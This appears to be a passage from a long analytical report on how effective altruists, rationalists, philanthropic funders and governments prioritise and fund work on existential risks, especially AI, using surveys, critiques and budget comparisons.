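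These results are compatible if experts expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad, than the public does. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 41 percent of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share of the public. Someone with that view can be enthusiastic about AI and still think it might cause a disaster. The public's dislike of AI seems to come more from everyday harms than from fear of disaster. When UCL's researchers and the British public chose from lists of harms, both groups put disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime at the top.

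The little evidence available on priorities suggests that a future elite is less concerned than the public. In 2024, about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement that 70 percent of voters had supported a year earlier. This is weak evidence for a general claim, because the two polls were run by different organisations and students are not yet an elite.

A better test would be to ask the public, legislators, economists, editors and well-known authors the same question about extinction. None of these surveys does that, and they mostly cover people who build AI, study it or make policy about it, who have more reason than most to have considered the danger. High estimates from them don't rule out that the wider elite hardly thinks about extinction.

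## How much effective altruists and rationalists engage with existential risk

Effective altruists and rationalists have surveyed themselves for more than a decade, so their views on existential risk are far better documented than those of editors, economists or ministers. They pay a lot of attention to the subject, and they disagree about it more than most outsiders think.

### How the concern reached effective altruism

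Concern about existential risk reached effective altruism partly through Oxford. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005, according to *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021). In that article, the philosopher Émile Torres attacks many of the institute's ideas, which Torres once shared.

The institute studied many dangers besides AI. At its conference in July 2008 it asked participants to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these medians:

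| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons built with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| The single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

Participants thought nuclear war was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. They seem to have assumed that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone else, whereas many people would survive even a terrible nuclear war. These were informal guesses by people who had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, but they help explain why people who worry about extinction, rather than very large disasters in general, so often work on AI.

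The other route was online. Yudkowsky had co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. From 2006 he wrote hundreds of essays for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Most were about how to think clearly, and he hoped that people who learned to do so would take superintelligence seriously. These essays, known as the Sequences, became the founding texts of LessWrong. He also wrote a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction about a boy who applies scientific reasoning to magic. In Scott Alexander's *2014 Survey Results*, a quarter of the 1,503 LessWrong readers surveyed had found the forum through that story.

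Effective altruism began separately from the rationalist community, with a focus on charities for the global poor, but the two groups soon mixed. Ord worked at Bostrom's institute, which shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2014, 28 percent of the LessWrong readers in Alexander's survey called themselves effective altruists.

Many effective altruists joined to fight poverty and later switched to another cause. In 2019 the nonprofit Rethink Charity asked 1,944 effective altruists whether they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had started with, and 42 percent did. Most of those who explained the change had moved away from global poverty. Among people who put the long-term future first, 55 percent had changed cause since joining. The movement's concern for the long-term future therefore cannot come only from attracting people who already prioritised it,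 although people whose views moved the other way may have left and not taken the survey.

### What effective altruists put first

When the EA Survey began in 2015, global poverty was clearly the top cause. By 2019 it was still the most popular single cause, but when respondents had to choose one broad area, 41 percent chose the long-term future and reducing catastrophic and existential risk. Singer had recently warned that making existential risk the public face of effective altruism would make it less likely to become a broad movement.

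In 2024 AI risk caught up with global health and poverty in ratings of how much effective altruists should prioritise each cause. About 1,850 people rated the causes on a scale from no resources to top priority, and they could give more than one cause the highest rating.

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 70% |
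| Animal welfare | 21% | About 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

The same survey asked respondents how they would divide the movement's resources. On average, they gave about 35 percent to longtermist causes, 37 percent to causes that help people in the near term, and 24 percent to causes that help animals in the near term. The longtermist category explicitly included global catastrophic risks, so someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years but has no view about the distant future would probably also have put resources for reducing that risk there.

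The averages combine two groups with different priorities. People who called themselves highly engaged gave 38.9 percent to longtermist causes and 29.6 percent to near-term human ones, while the less engaged gave 29.7 and 45.8 percent. The previous survey, conducted in 2022 with about 3,000 respondents, found the same pattern. Elsey and Moss reported in *EA Survey* that 47 percent of the highly engaged gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, and 13 percent only to a near-term human one. Among the less engaged, the figures were 26 and 31 percent.

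In a supplementary survey from December 2023 to January 2024, about 600 effective altruists allocated an average of 23 percent of resources to AI and 16 percent to other existential risks. In 2019, leaders of the movement's organisations allocated more to AI and less to global health than these members did.

A large part of the effective altruism movement focuses on existential risk, but most of it does not. Existential risk is the largest concern of the people most involved, yet even they want to spend most of the money on other causes. In 2022, 36 percent of survey respondents did not give their highest rating to any longtermist cause. These figures are likely to exaggerate the wider movement's commitment, because people who fill in long surveys are usually keener than those who do not. More than half of the 2022 respondents were highly engaged.

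Effective altruists' concern about existential risk increasingly centers on AI. Their ratings of AI risk have risen steadily since 2015, and only AI risk and animal welfare have risen since 2022. Biosecurity has slipped, while nuclear security and the remaining existential risks have fallen from their peak. The analysis of the 2024 results puts that peak in 2020 but attributes it partly to the war in Ukraine, which reached full scale only in 2022. Elsey and Moss had found that concern about nuclear weapons rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, so nuclear security seems more likely to have peaked in 2022. Either way, effective altruists were giving nuclear weapons a lower priority by 2024, while Russia was still threatening to use them.

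The survey asks what effective altruists should prioritise, not what the world should, so people can rate a cause low without thinking the danger is small. Someone might rate climate change low because governments already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it and a small movement would add little. In 2024 climate change divided respondents more than most causes did, with 35 percent wanting it at or near the top and 38 percent wanting it to get few resources or none.

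### What LessWrong readers expect

For a long time, LessWrong readers thought something other than AI was more likely to cause a catastrophe, despite the site's reputation as a forum about AI doom. In 2014 Alexander asked them which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100. An engineered pandemic came first with 20.6 percent, followed by unfriendly AI with 16.2, nuclear war with 15.8 and environmental collapse with 14.5. In 2012 AI had come third, behind environmental collapse.

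The 2012 result surprised one reader, who wondered whether the forum was spending its time on the wrong risks. Another pointed out that a disaster that kills 90 percent of humanity is not necessarily existential in Bostrom's sense, so a reader could consistently think a pandemic is more likely to kill that many people and still worry more about AI.

In the 2014 survey, supporters of MIRI's mission appear to have seen slightly more risk of a global catastrophe than other readers did, as one would expect. Alexander read the results the opposite way and thought it strange that belief in this risk was rarer among readers who agreed with typical LessWrong views, including support for MIRI. But the question appears to have asked, as it did in 2012, for the chance that humanity would reach 2100 *without* such a catastrophe, in which case a higher answer meant less perceived risk.

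The median answer implied a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe on that scale in 2014 and a 30 percent chance in 2024. However, only 279 people answered the 2024 survey, and one of them complained that the question contained a confusing double negative, which may have led some people to give the opposite of the answer they intended.

In 2014, at least three quarters of the readers who answered had given nothing to MIRI or its sister organisation in the past year, and at least three quarters had given nothing to other charities working on existential risk. More than a third of respondents were students, so many had little to give.

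AI has since become much more prominent on the forum. The share of respondents who worked or studied in AI rose from 3 percent in 2014 to 15 percent in 2024. About half of respondents in 2024 considered themselves at least loosely part of the AI alignment community. In 2023, readers rated whether the forum's turn towards AI had been good for the world, giving it an average of 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. When asked to name the best and worst things about LessWrong, many said the AI content was the best, and many others said it was the worst.

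These surveys reach well beyond committed rationalists. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* also invited people who consider themselves only "rationalist adjacent". In 2024, only 26 percent of respondents said without qualification that they belonged to effective altruism, while another 31 percent said they "sorta" did. Adding the two movements together would therefore count many people twice, but treating them as one would be wrong for the 43 percent who said no.

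### Whose idea of catastrophe?

People can pay a great deal of attention to a subject and still think about it badly. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, welcome the growth of the field but argue in *Democratising Risk* that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated it from the start. They say this approach combines three beliefs:

- Transhumanism: there is great value in people becoming, or giving way to, beings with longer, richer and happier lives than humans can have.
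- Total utilitarianism: the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing in total, so creating more happy people is good in itself.
- Strong longtermism: in at least some important decisions, people should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very distant future.

These beliefs matter because they affect what counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the most advanced technology possible. If people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years but made no major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe under his definition, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree.

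They argue that nobody knows which moral theory is right, and that it is dangerous for a small group, centred on a few elite universities and the San Francisco Bay Area and dependent on a few very rich donors, to decide for everyone which risks are worth taking. They do not claim that an unpopular view must be false. They fear "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do great harm. They want researchers to study what could kill large numbers of people separately from the question of which futures are desirable, and to give the public more say in that question.

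There is good evidence that these communities have unusual moral views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its results. Among LessWrong readers, the share was 60 percent in 2014 and 62 percent in 2024.

But most effective altruists do not accept all of these ideas. In 2022, 46 percent agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37 percent disagreed. The answers clustered at the two ends of the scale, so the movement is divided on longtermism. Only 27 percent agreed that most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings, and 43 percent disagreed. Such a future is close to the one that Cremer and Kemp describe.

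These ideas tend to go together, and people who hold them give AI risk a higher priority. The ideas are much less closely linked to concern about pandemics or nuclear war. The "techno-utopian" label therefore fits people who prioritise AI better than it fits people who prioritise biosecurity.

A survey of members cannot fully rebut Cremer and Kemp, because they mainly criticize the most influential books and papers. Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had more than a thousand citations between them when Cremer and Kemp wrote. They also call the approach an "ideal type", meaning a simplified model that no single author has to match in every detail. This makes their account more accurate but harder to test, since a writer who rejects one of its beliefs can still count as an example.

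A reader of the 2024 results argued that many effective altruists think AI could be dangerous within ten years, which is reason enough to act without considering future generations. The survey team replied that people who rated AI risk highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category and were much more likely to agree with the statement about the long-term future. The difference in giving is weak evidence, since that category included all global catastrophic risks, but the difference in agreement is stronger. The argument for working on AI may not depend on longtermism, but the effective altruists who accept it are disproportionately longtermists.

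### Is longtermism a dangerous ideology?

In Current Affairs, Torres makes the much harsher accusation that longtermism gives the rich a moral excuse to ignore suffering that falls short of extinction. Torres cites a calculation by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves that, if 100 trillion people are still to come, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres says that if Greaves and MacAskill had to choose between a button that would save a million living people and one that would make that tiny reduction in risk, their reasoning would require them to toss a coin.

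Torres finds the same reasoning behind longtermists' attitude to climate change. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given large sums to Bostrom's institute, said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was a runaway scenario. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000, and from AI at 1 in 10. Bostrom has written that the worst disasters in history, though tragic for the people they affected, are "mere ripples" from the point of view of humanity as a whole.

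The most damaging passage that Torres quotes comes from a 2013 dissertation by Nick Beckstead, who later directed grants to Bostrom's institute. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries produce and innovate more. He drew this conclusion tentatively, and noted that the two lives matter about equally by ordinary humanitarian standards. But it does follow from judging lives by their effects on the far future, and Torres is right that readers should know about it.

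Effective altruists do not follow this reasoning consistently. If they did, they would give almost nothing to the global poor. Even the highly engaged, who are the most sympathetic to longtermism, wanted to give 30 percent of resources to people in the near term, which would mostly go to poor countries. Torres's argument is therefore much stronger against the philosophy than against the movement's overall behaviour. The survey supports Torres more on climate change, which the highly engaged rated well below most other causes in 2022.

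In a 2024 paper, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru grouped effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism with transhumanism and three related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and traced them all to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that the people racing to build AGI and the people warning that it could kill everyone share one ideology, and that both groups distract from the harm AI does now. They want developers to build systems with limited, well-defined purposes, which engineers can properly test.

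James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had already replied in 2023, when the acronym was new. They called the idea a conspiracy theory that lumps together people with very different politics. The EA Survey partly supports them, since the movement splits 46 to 37 on longtermism and so does not share a single creed. The history of an idea also cannot show whether it is true. If advanced AI is likely to escape human control, it is just as dangerous whatever the first people to say so believed about human enhancement. But Gebru and Torres's proposal to build only limited systems does not depend on that history either, and many people who fear extinction would welcome it.

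### Can members disagree?

Cremer and Kemp had trouble getting their criticism heard. When they released the first version of their paper in late 2021, Cremer wrote that it was the 28th draft, that more than 20 people had reviewed it, and that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some people, often senior scholars, had told them that the techno-utopian approach did not exist, and had then tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear of offending donors. Cremer did not know whether these fears were justified, but thought that a field in which people have them is not free.

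MacAskill replied publicly within days. He said it pained him that people had discouraged them, and offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. His offer counts against the idea that the movement's leaders punish all dissent. It also illustrates the problem, because critics would depend on funding from the people they were criticising.

In January 2023 about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously posted a much longer critique. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed two months earlier. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors and was later convicted of fraud. The group quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who had observed that hardly anyone at the FTX Future Fund foresaw the "existential risk" to the fund itself. Cowen doubted that such people could predict the end of humanity.

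Missing the fraud at FTX is weak evidence that effective altruists judge existential risk badly. Professional investors who had put large sums into FTX missed it too, and knowing about viruses or machine learning does not help anyone audit an exchange. The treatment of people who did raise concerns is better evidence against the group. Before the collapse, someone warned about conflicts of interest and about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried, in an essay entered in a contest for criticisms of effective altruism. The writer used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, and the essay won nothing. Another person gave reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried in a comment, which readers heavily downvoted and the writer eventually deleted.

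The group complained more generally about deference and the concentration of power. They said that effective altruists usually use "value-aligned" to mean that someone accepts a set of orthodox views, including utilitarianism, longtermism and Bostrom's approach to existential risk, rather than that the person wants to do the most good. They also said that a small number of funders with similar backgrounds and close social ties decide who gets paid. According to the group, the movement welcomes "shallow" criticism, such as a correction to a cost estimate, but resists "deep" criticism of its leaders or basic methods.

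Alexander had argued almost the opposite in 2022. He thought that effective altruists enjoyed sweeping criticism of their whole outlook, because it let them feel humble without having to change anything, and that they found specific criticism harder to take. Both accounts can be true, since a movement might applaud an essay on its lack of diversity and ignore one that names a donor. The warning about Bankman-Fried was specific and also threatened the movement's funding.

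The EA Survey partly measures deference. In 2022, 23 percent of respondents agreed that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts on most topics rather than embrace contrarian views, while 46 percent disagreed. Support for deferring fell slightly by 2024. Highly engaged members and people who gave AI risk a high priority were less willing to defer than others.

This independence could be a sign of arrogance, and the anonymous group would probably think so, since it complains that funders prefer inexperienced insiders to outside experts. But when the movement took up AI risk, few mainstream experts were discussing it, so anyone who deferred to them would have ignored the subject. Matthews did that in 2015 and now regrets it. There is less reason to be contrarian about AI now, because Hinton and Bengio share the concern, and the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance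 of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 percent. An effective altruist could now defer to those researchers and still take the danger seriously, although the much higher estimates common among leaders of the field would be harder to justify.

The survey question covers only deference to outsiders. Someone can reject the advice of mainstream economists and still believe whatever Bostrom or Ord writes, and the anonymous group worried most about deference to insiders like them.

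## Where the money and the careers go

Spending money or working time on a cause is usually better evidence of concern than a speech or a survey answer, because both are limited. A foundation cannot spend the same dollar on AI safety and on mosquito nets, whereas signing a statement takes almost no effort. Economists call an act that uses up something valuable a costly signal.

Budgets can still mislead, because one budget often serves several aims. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI for the American government, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million. Part of the money would pay for testing AI for cyber, chemical and biological dangers. But the request is also meant to speed up innovation and bring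 about American "marketplace dominance", so counting all $28 million as spending on safety would be wrong.

A small budget may also mean that a risk is cheap to reduce, as with large asteroids. And a larger donation isn't always a bigger sacrifice, since a student who gives away $1,000 may feel it more than a billionaire who gives away $100 million.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder aligned with effective altruism. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50 percent from 2024. Its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

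The share of the total that went to catastrophic risks depends on which work is counted. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and $65 million for biosecurity. Moore (2026), who works for Giving What We Can, estimates that about half of Coefficient's money went to reducing global catastrophic risk of all kinds.

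| What counts, 2025 | Amount | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | $157 million | 16% |
| All technical AI safety, security and field-building | $351 million | 35% |
| The same, plus biosecurity | $416 million | 42% |
| All work on global catastrophic risk | About $500 million | About 50% |

In March 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By the autumn that giving was on track to exceed $1 billion. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is the $160 million it has approved for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Biosecurity had received more than $150 million.

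Coefficient still funds work to help the global poor. Its largest grant, according to Coefficient Giving, was $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, funded jointly with GiveWell. It also promised $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. If AI and biosecurity receive about $1.15 billion, their share of Coefficient's giving cannot be much above 53 percent, and it is lower once animal welfare and other causes are included. The amount for catastrophic risks has more than doubled, but its share of the total is probably still about half.

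That share may soon fall. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core recommendations in 2027 and another $2 billion for malaria over two years. If Coefficient splits the malaria money evenly between the years, funding for catastrophic risks would need to reach about $2.5 billion in 2027 to match these two commitments alone. However, the grants actually made may differ from the commitments. By the end of November, Coefficient had made only about $373 million of the grants that GiveWell recommended in 2026.

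### How much of this comes from ordinary effective altruists?

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. Other donors provided just over $200 million of the total in 2025. The table above is therefore better evidence of what the couple and their advisers care about than of what thousands of effective altruists do with their own money.

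Moore's estimates for the wider network cover more than 70 organisations that raise money for effective charities or decide where it should go. About 30 percent of the money they moved in 2025 went to catastrophic risks, up from about 20 percent in 2024. Without Coefficient, the share was about 10 percent and had fallen. Also excluding GiveWell, which funds only global health, raises the share to about 20 percent. Effective altruists who took the EA Survey said about 35 percent should go to longtermist causes, so the share outside Coefficient is lower than they say it should be. Many people who donate through GiveWell have never taken the survey and may have no interest in effective altruism, so the gap does not prove hypocrisy.

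Moore's percentages are rough estimates made with help from an AI model. They are consistent with each other only if the network moved about $2 billion in total, including about $600 million for catastrophic risks.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, also depends on large gifts. It directed over $50 million in 2025, but the 2,171 people who gave to its public fund for risks from emerging technology contributed only $1.5 million, an average of about $700. Many of them may have sacrificed more than the rich donors who gave the rest.

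The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what 11 funders gave to AI safety. Its figures, which are best guesses and count some grants twice, add up to about $550 million for 2025, nearly three quarters of it from Coefficient. The total expected for 2026 is almost $1.8 billion. Longview alone might move $350 million, a forecast made by doubling what it moved in the first half of the year.

Some of these funders are not effective altruists. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. The bulletin bases this estimate on the foundation's work on "AI resilience", which includes AI's effects on young people as well as biosecurity and model safety. Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025, but most of its AI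 funding supports useful applications and faster progress.

Much more money may follow, because many potential donors own shares in AI companies. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity (KQED, *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). Olson expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations (2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Berger projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies list (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Nobody knows how much of this money will go to preventing catastrophe.

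This makes the sums harder to interpret as evidence of concern, since giving could double or collapse with share prices while donors' priorities stayed the same. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026), the founder of the funding platform Manifund asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80 percent of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported that Claude put the chance at 10 percent, but would have guessed higher themselves. Stan suggests that outside scrutiny of AI companies may also come to depend on how much those companies are worth, because Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, depends on money from Coefficient.

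### What governments spend on AI safety

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best-funded government bodies for testing advanced AI. The science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. The £60 million a year comes to 0.4 percent of the ministry's research budget of £58.5 billion for the four years from 2026. In October 2026 the government added £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If all of it falls within those four years, the share rises to 0.6 percent.

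DSIT reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute studies loss of control as well as dangers well short of extinction, including cyberattacks.

The United States spends far less than Britain. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to the news site FedScoop. NIST's own presentation gives $11 million, and the think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million. Even by the highest figure, Britain gives its institute about six times as much, although the American economy is roughly eight times larger.

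Some members of Congress want to change this. A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. The administration has requested $28 million for CAISI while proposing to cut its parent agency, NIST, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. CAISI's share of NIST's budget would rise from 0.6 to 3.3 percent. That rise comes partly from the cuts to the rest of NIST, but the administration is still showing a preference for CAISI by protecting it while cutting NIST by half.

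### The treaty and the restaurant

In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that the Biological Weapons Convention had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The money pays for meetings of the treaty's members and a tiny secretariat in Geneva.

The comparison almost certainly still holds, because governments agreed in 2022 to add one post to the secretariat, while a typical American McDonald's now takes in about $4 million a year. Countries also pay for some work on the treaty separately. Canada is giving 4.5 million Canadian dollars between 2026 and 2029 to persuade more countries to join and to help members meet their obligations, according to the Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*. That is about US$1 million a year, nearly three quarters of the small budget Ord cited. The secretariat has also sought outside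 money for its work in Africa, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a more informative comparison than the restaurant. It has about 500 staff and spends roughly 80 million euros a year. Most of the difference arises because the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological one does not. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The biological treaty's small budget therefore follows from a political decision that governments discussed at length, and is weak evidence that they forgot about the danger.

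The budget also does not measure what the world spends on preventing biological attacks. Intelligence agencies, police forces and laboratory regulators do most of that work. CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. The treaty is partly responsible for that, although the Soviet programme showed how badly a country could cheat.

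### Pandemics, asteroids and nuclear weapons

Governments spend far more on pandemics than philanthropists do. In 2024 the United States gave about $2.8 billion to three programmes that develop, buy and store medical supplies for health emergencies: the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, Project BioShield and the Strategic National Stockpile. That is more than 40 times what Coefficient spent on biosecurity in 2025. The money is not secure, however. In August 2025 the health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, a technology that could help produce a vaccine against a new virus quickly.

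The three programmes also cover much besides existential risk, such as anthrax vaccines. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so it could not start a pandemic. Coefficient concentrates on the worst cases. Its biosecurity programme plans for four kinds of protection: masks and other protective equipment, buildings that slow the spread of germs, detectors that can pick up an unknown pathogen, and medicines that scientists can develop quickly. It has also funded work on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria.

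Britain's new spending falls between the two. HM Treasury has announced £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits probably cost the companies much less, since each company pays only for the computing power used.

Asteroids are the clearest case of governments leading. NASA has spent roughly $150 million to $300 million a year on planetary defence in the 2020s. In 2022, it changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, in a mission that cost about $325 million. Effective altruists spend almost nothing on asteroids, mainly because governments already have the problem under control. Spending on asteroids is therefore a poor measure of how much a group cares about human survival.

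Nuclear spending is the hardest to classify. In 2024 the American agency responsible for the country's warheads received about $2.6 billion to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and materials, and about $19 billion for the warheads themselves. Supporters of deterrence believe that spending on warheads makes nuclear war less likely, while many disarmament campaigners believe the opposite, and budget figures aren't enough to tell who is right.

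The MacArthur Foundation, long the largest private funder of nuclear policy work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field after a final round of grants. Annual private funding then fell from around $50 million to around $30 million. MacArthur's departure is evidence that an established part of the American elite lost interest, or lost hope of achieving much. Longview, an effective altruist organisation, is now trying to rebuild a field that older institutions had supported for decades. It has helped to start a $10 million consortium, and had four nuclear grantmakers going into 2026, compared with six for AI.

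### What AI companies spend

The companies that build advanced AI could outspend every funder above, but they publish much less about their safety spending than Coefficient does about its grants. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned the following May, saying it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

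Even full accounts would not clearly show how much a company cares about extinction. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces one danger but also improves the product, so a company would pay for much of it without any concern about extinction. Career choices are hard to interpret for the same reason. According to Berger's letter, some of the people Coefficient tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company. Someone who takes the company job may be just as worried about extinction as someone who gives up that money to become a grantmaker, but taking the job is much weaker evidence of that worry.

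### How many people do this work?

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the best-documented count, estimates that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar subjects. In 2022 the same author estimated a total of 400.

The author found organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visited their websites and guessed how many staff worked on safety. Some entries are too high. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 people and then 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

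A bigger problem, which another reader pointed out, is that the list covers people at AI safety *organisations* and leaves out many academics who do the same work in ordinary university departments. It also lists only 50 technical staff at the British institute, about half the number in DSIT's later report. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* cites a higher estimate of "a few thousand people", though they work on a wider range of AI dangers. A range of about 1,000 to 3,000 seems reasonable for 2025, and the current figure must be higher after a year in which funding roughly tripled.

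Not all of these people are effective altruists. At least 130 on the list work for public bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States, and about 110 work for Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Coefficient has also given $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman is spending his own time on existential risk, but he belongs to the intellectual elite because of his work in mathematics, which won him the Fields Medal, the field's best-known prize.

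More people want to do this work than can find a place. MATS, a training programme in AI safety, began as a student side project with five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full time in the field. It accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, so counting jobs understates how many people are willing to change careers. Coefficient says that a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its own growth.

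Nobody has published an equally careful list for biosecurity or nuclear risk, but budgets allow a rough estimate. If each worker costs $150,000 to $300,000 a year including overheads, Coefficient's $65 million for biosecurity in 2025 could have supported at most about 200 to 400 people. Private nuclear funding of $30 million could support 100 to 200. Governments employ many more. The International Atomic Energy Agency has about 2,500 staff, and roughly a third of them work on checking that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. National health agencies employ many thousands of people on infectious disease, though few of them would describe their job as preventing extinction.

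### Absolute sums and shares

Measured in dollars, private donors lead on AI and governments lead on everything else.

| Danger | Government spending | Private spending |
|---|---|---|
| AI | UK institute £66 million (2025/26); CAISI $10–15 million (2026) | About $550 million (2025); perhaps $1.8 billion (2026) |
| Pandemics | Three US programmes, about $2.8 billion (2024) | Coefficient, $65 million (2025) |
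| Asteroids | NASA, roughly $150–300 million a year | Very little |
| Nuclear weapons | US non-proliferation, about $2.6 billion (2024) | About $30 million a year |

The private column for AI leaves out the companies' own safety budgets, and the government column covers only two countries, but neither omission is likely to change who spends the most on pandemics. Ord's figure of roughly $1 billion a year for the whole world is out of date if AI safety grants are counted, because Coefficient expects to commit more than that to AI alone in 2026.

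Effective altruist funders devote a far larger share of their resources to catastrophic risks than other elites do. About half of Coefficient's giving goes to these risks, as does about 30 percent of giving across the whole network. The American programmes in the table add up to less than 0.1 percent of the roughly $6.8 trillion the federal government spent in 2024.

This comparison is unfair to governments, which have to pay for pensions, hospitals and schools, while foundations can choose their causes freely. Other donors are a fairer comparison. Americans gave about $590 billion to charity in 2024. The effective altruist network directed about $600 million to catastrophic risks a year later, which would be about 0.1 percent of that total, though some of the money came from outside the United States. If other donors gave to these risks at even a tenth of the network's rate, they would provide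 nearly $18 billion a year, far more than any list of funders shows for AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk combined.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as existential-risk spending. Including the $19 billion for American warheads raises the federal share to nearly 0.4 percent. A definition limited to work on dangers that could plausibly kill everyone would exclude most of the medical stockpile and make the government total much smaller.

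The comparison depends most on whether climate spending counts as spending on existential risk. The world invests well over $1 trillion a year in cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate, and Britain alone had about 690,900 full-time equivalent green jobs in 2023. Moore estimates that the effective altruist network gives about 5 percent of its money to climate change. Counting all climate spending raises the share of the network's money that goes to existential risk from 30 to 35 percent, but it increases the rest of the world's spending on existential risk more than a hundredfold.

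## How far elite attention came from effective altruists

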